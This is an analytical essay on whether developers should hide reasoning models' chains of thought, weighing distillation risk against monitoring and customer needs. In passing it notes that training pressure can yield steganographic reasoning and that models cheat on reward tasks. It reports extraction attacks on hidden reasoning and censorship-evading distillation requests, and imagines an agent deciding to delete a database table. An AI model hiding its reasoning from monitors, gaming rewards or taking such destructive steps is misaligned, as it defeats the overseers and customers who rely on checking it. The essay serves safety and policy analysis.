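In 2024, OpenAI linked two decisions that a developer can make separately: whether to show a model's reasoning and whether to train the reasoning itself. A developer can show the reasoning without ever rewarding or penalising the model for it, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss.

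But a developer that shows the reasoning may be tempted to tidy it, and *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* lists this among OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) also warns that developers have incentives to apply training pressure to the reasoning. DeepSeek, which let people read R1's reasoning, did train it for language consistency and harmlessness.

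gpt-oss is not a perfect counterexample. OpenAI released it with a warning against showing the reasoning to users, and a user who does see something offensive will usually be in another company's application. A developer that shows raw reasoning to millions of people in its own chat app will receive the complaints itself. The pressure may therefore come from showing the reasoning under the developer's own name more than from making it available.

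Two developers are too few to settle this. DeepSeek might have trained R1's reasoning the same way without complaints from users. OpenAI's researchers had recently published their warning about penalising reasoning, so OpenAI had an unusual reason to avoid doing so. A better test would follow one developer over several models, before and after it began showing reasoning in its app, and measure whether the same monitor caught less of the models' misbehaviour afterwards.

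Hiding the reasoning also prevents outsiders from checking how a closed developer's training has affected it. The public knows about Google's accidental penalty only because Google reported it. Researchers can't see how OpenAI trained gpt-oss either, but they can give it tasks that reward cheating and read its reasoning. A developer that hides reasoning to keep it informative could still let independent researchers read it, since they are unlikely to press for changes to its tone.

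### Competitive secrecy

OpenAI used similar techniques to train gpt-oss and o3 to reason, according to the gpt-oss model card. It kept the raw reasoning of o3, a closed model, hidden. But since the release of gpt-oss in August 2025, anyone has been able to read how a similarly trained model plans its work, checks a step or starts again after a mistake. OpenAI evidently did not think this general style of reasoning was too valuable to publish.

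OpenAI still gave away less than it would have by publishing o3's own traces. The gpt-oss traces don't reveal which tasks OpenAI used in training or how it scored them. gpt-oss-120b was also a weaker model. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, it averaged 81.3% at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 88.8% for o3.

DeepSeek had published R1 and its visible reasoning more than six months before OpenAI's open-weight release, so OpenAI was no longer revealing something that only closed developers had. The release is good evidence that this kind of secret loses its value quickly, but it doesn't show that the reasoning of OpenAI's newest model has no value to a competitor.

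### What a copying model learns from a trace

In distillation, the model that supplies the examples is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The simplest method adjusts the student's weights, $\theta$, to make the teacher's text more likely. With a question $x$, reasoning $r$ and answer $a$, training on a full trace reduces

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \; - \; \sum_j \log p_\theta(a_j \mid x, r, a_{<j})$$

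If the teacher's reasoning is hidden, the first sum disappears, and the student has to learn the answer directly from the question:

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_j \log p_\theta(a_j \mid x, a_{<j})$$

Suppose a teacher model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer. A student model trained on the full text has 2,100 tokens to imitate, including every intermediate step. A student trained on the answer alone has 100 tokens and none of the steps, and one trained on a summary falls somewhere in between.

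Much distillation is uncontroversial. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that companies including OpenAI sell customers tools for it. OpenAI uses the term "adversarial distillation" to mean copying another company's model without permission and releasing the copy without equivalent safeguards.

DeepSeek showed early on how effective reasoning traces are as training data. When it released R1 in January 2025, it also released smaller Llama and Qwen models that it had trained on R1's outputs, including the reasoning. According to the benchmark site CodeSOTA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama version scored 94.5% on the mathematics test MATH-500, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 94.3%. R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 97.3%, only three points more than the Qwen version, which is about a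 twentieth of its size.

These scores don't show how much the students learned from R1, because Qwen models were already good at this test. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports a score of 71.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, before further training. The students may also have been further behind R1 on other kinds of problems. But DeepSeek had allowed anyone to distill R1, so other developers could try the same thing with their own models.

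OpenAI's November post reports a more careful test of what the raw reasoning adds. The teacher was a closed model of about Astra's ability, working on programming and defensive security tasks. The students were two copies of one model, one trained on the reasoning summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

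OpenAI tested the students on two security benchmarks. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs inside web browsers. The table gives the scores that 日本時事新聞 reports, with the number of tokens each student could use:

| Test | Stage | Token budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
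| ExploitBench | After it | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After it | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After it | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests with the large budget, but worse on ExploitBench with the small one. Perhaps it had learned a long-winded way of working that helps only when the budget is large enough, though the experiment didn't test this.

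OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning limits how much ability a copy can gain. The scores support this, but they also show that showing only summaries gives weak protection. After light reinforcement learning, the student taught on summaries scored 26.2% and 30.6%, higher than the 20.3% and 13.3% that the student taught on full traces scored before that step.

Further training did not consistently close the gap between the students, either. On SEC-bench Pro the advantage of full traces fell from 11.8 points to 7.8, but on ExploitBench it rose from 6.4 to 9.8. OpenAI used one starting model and one training procedure, and plans to try others. It also has a commercial interest in the result, so an independent replication would be valuable. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment with Astra's traces, but they could run it with an open-weight teacher.

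### Copying from summaries and visible outputs

Four days after OpenAI's post, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (*CoT-Proxy*, 2026) reported that a student model can learn a great deal without any of the teacher's raw reasoning. They trained students to imitate a teacher's actions, such as its commands to other software, while leaving the students' reasoning sections empty. When the students were allowed to reason again, they reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher. In some runs, the researchers also added short summaries of the teacher's reasoning.

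They tested the students on AppWorld, in which a model carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps:

| Teacher | Material | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | Qwen3-32B | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | Qwen3-4B | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and short summaries | Qwen3-4B | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible outputs and the API's summaries | Qwen3-4B | 7% | 48% |

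GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed OpenAI model. Training on its outputs and summaries also raised Qwen3-4B's score from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI compared a student trained on full traces with one trained on summaries, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues compared students before and after training on visible material. Summaries can raise a student from 7% to 48%, and full traces might raise it further. Only OpenAI could easily test this, because Luna's full reasoning is hidden.

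One result from *CoT-Proxy* supports OpenAI's position. Actions alone raised Qwen3-4B's score by 11 points, and adding short summaries raised it by another 17, so information about the teacher's reasoning was very useful to the student. But a closed developer acting on this result would have to reconsider its summaries too, since Luna's API returned them.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues report results that are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. They argue that researchers usually test defences immediately after distillation, although a real copier would probably continue with reinforcement learning. They found that after this step, data that is easy to get from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI also included reinforcement learning and still found an advantage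 for full traces, but only "at higher inference budgets", according to the agency report in Webindia123, *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026).

The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. OpenAI's round of reinforcement learning was light, and a longer one might have brought its students closer together. OpenAI also tested security skills, where a single task can take hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the details of a long trace may matter more.

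The copiers may also have made better use of what they could see. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence will probably fail if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. OpenAI trained its student model on the summaries as they were. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, another closed OpenAI model, it scored 16.4% on MATH-500. It scored 52.4% when they trained it on reasoning reconstructed from the same kind of material. OpenAI's experiment may therefore overestimate how much summaries protect against a determined copier.

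Some copiers want things other than reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. Many targeted Claude's reasoning, but others had Claude grade answers to produce rewards for training another model, or asked it for versions of politically sensitive questions that would get past censorship. Grades are ordinary output, so Anthropic can't hide them from a customer who asks for them.

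For this reason, limiting how much a copier can collect may matter as much as hiding the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on the copier's computing power and how many outputs the copier can obtain. OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Javaheri and colleagues also think defences that look at large batches of requests could work better than ones that protect each reply separately.

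### Can closed developers keep the reasoning secret?

People have already extracted protected reasoning from closed products. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity it stopped in July 2026 to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but this is OpenAI's own judgment. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company published no technical evidence for the link and declined to provide more information, citing security.

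OpenAI has since improved its protection. In its internal tests, attempts to obtain the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Anthropic says its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

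Even at 0.9%, the higher of OpenAI's new rates, raw traces would be hard to collect in bulk. An attacker would get about 90 traces from 10,000 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 questions to train their student models. Real attackers may succeed more or less often than OpenAI's test attackers. But if these figures are roughly right, copiers will have more reason to use the summaries and ordinary outputs that OpenAI's customers already receive.

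### Does it matter that open models are weaker?

Developers of closed models can reply that the published reasoning of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen comes from weaker models, so it doesn't show that publishing the reasoning of the strongest models would be safe. *CoT-Proxy* offers some evidence that better teachers are more useful to copiers. Qwen3-4B reached 48% after training on Luna's visible outputs and summaries, and 35% after training on the actions and summaries of the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B.

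How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the tests. Raschka estimated that the gap was about three months in early December 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an undated tracker based on scores from the same testing firm, gives 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

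These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they have never seen, so the private tests may be a better guide to general ability.

On any of these estimates, the argument that open models are weaker holds only for a limited time after a closed model's release. If a closed model comes out in January and an open-weight model matches it in April, then from April a copier can read and train on the raw reasoning of a model with about the same ability, often with permission. Hiding the January model's reasoning then protects much less than it did. A closed developer whose only concern was distillation could publish the raw reasoning of its older models once open-weight models had caught up.

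OpenAI used similar logic when it released gpt-oss. It asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and decided it would not, because on most of its tests at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well. OpenAI could ask the same question about showing the reasoning of an old closed model, though the answer might well be different for its newest model.

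An open-weight model that matches a closed one on average may still be worse at biology or hacking. A developer would need to compare the two on dangerous skills specifically before publishing the closed model's reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning might also be part of why open models are behind. CNAS lists distillation alongside chip smuggling and industrial espionage as ways to close the gap. If open-weight developers have been catching up partly by learning from closed models, publishing the closed models' traces would help them catch up faster. The three-month gap would then be partly a result of hiding the traces, so closed developers couldn't use it to predict what would happen if they published them. None of the estimates above separates the effect of distillation from that of open-weight developers' own research.

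Some of the abilities that closed developers worry about are already available in open-weight models. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Anyone running GLM 5.3 can record its reasoning and use it to train another model. Hiding Astra's reasoning can't prevent that, but it might delay the spread of abilities that Astra has and GLM 5.3 lacks.

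### What hidden reasoning costs customers

Willison objected to hidden reasoning on the day OpenAI announced o1. He builds on language models and wants to know how a model arrived at its output, so hiding key details felt to him "like a big step backwards". Two years later, O’Shei (2026) made a similar complaint about agents in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He accepts that the reasoning is not always reliable, but thinks it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

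Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space in a database, and the agent reasons, "The orders table is the largest, so I'll delete it." If the company's own monitor has access to the raw reasoning, it could stop the agent before it acts. Otherwise, it has only the command to check. A careful monitor would stop that too, but it would be more likely to miss an action that looks harmless without the reasoning, such as copying a file to the wrong place.

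Hiding the reasoning also complicates the software. Goedecke argues in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API* that OpenAI promoted its newer interface largely because of this. Customers who don't receive the reasoning can't send it back to the model on later turns. With the Responses API, OpenAI can keep the text on its own servers or give customers an encrypted copy to send back. Goedecke doesn't think OpenAI is necessarily wrong to keep the reasoning secret, but he objects to the company presenting the result as a simpler interface.

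The defences that OpenAI introduced with GPT-6.2 add to these drawbacks. If an application changes an earlier part of a conversation, the API discards the reasoning that came after the change. Applications routinely make such changes, for example to replace old messages with a summary or shorten a long search result. The model then has to redo the lost reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make its answers worse. OpenAI advises developers to change a conversation only by adding to the end, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations without losing the later reasoning. A deployer of gpt-oss also has rules to follow about old reasoning, but it can edit the conversation and keep whatever it needs.

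Anthropic has acknowledged similar drawbacks to its defences, according to 日本時事新聞. Some customers had to redesign their applications, and Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks. It says that it blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A deployer that sends a million requests a month could therefore pay for up to 1,000 legitimate requests that were blocked.

Closed developers can answer some of these complaints. A summary is easier for most end users to read, and there is little evidence that the raw text would help them catch more mistakes. Encrypted reasoning lets a model continue its work without exposing the text. Developers can also read the hidden reasoning to look for misbehaviour, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for leaving it untrained. If distillation spreads dangerous abilities, it could harm people who are not customers, and that risk should be weighed against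 the inconvenience to customers.

These answers are weakest for deployers whose agents can spend money or delete files. A summary may leave out the sentence that matters, and the developer's monitor may not check for the problems a particular customer cares about. A hotel chain might want to know whenever its booking agent considers offering a refund, but OpenAI would have no reason to treat that as misbehaviour.

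Closed developers could show these customers more without releasing the raw text, for example by rewriting it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) alter a teacher model's visible reasoning so that a student model learns less from it, and add a watermark to help identify copies. Customers would see more than a short summary, but an engineer looking for a fault couldn't be sure that the model had written a given line. Javaheri and colleagues' findings also cast doubt on how well such rewriting would work against a copier who then used reinforcement learning.

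The developer could also run the customer's monitor on its own servers and return only the result. The hotel chain would write a rule about refunds, OpenAI would check the hidden reasoning against it, and the chain would receive an alert with no text that a competitor could train on. The chain would have to trust OpenAI to run the check properly, and its engineers would still have no trace to read after a failure.

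A closed developer could also return raw reasoning to vetted customers, though they could still leak the traces or use them for training. OpenAI already has some experience of checking customers, because it requires companies that resell direct access to its models to apply for approval. A deployer that can't accept any of these arrangements can use an open-weight model instead. It will get all the reasoning, but the model will probably be at least three months behind, and the deployer will have to hide the reasoning from its users itself.
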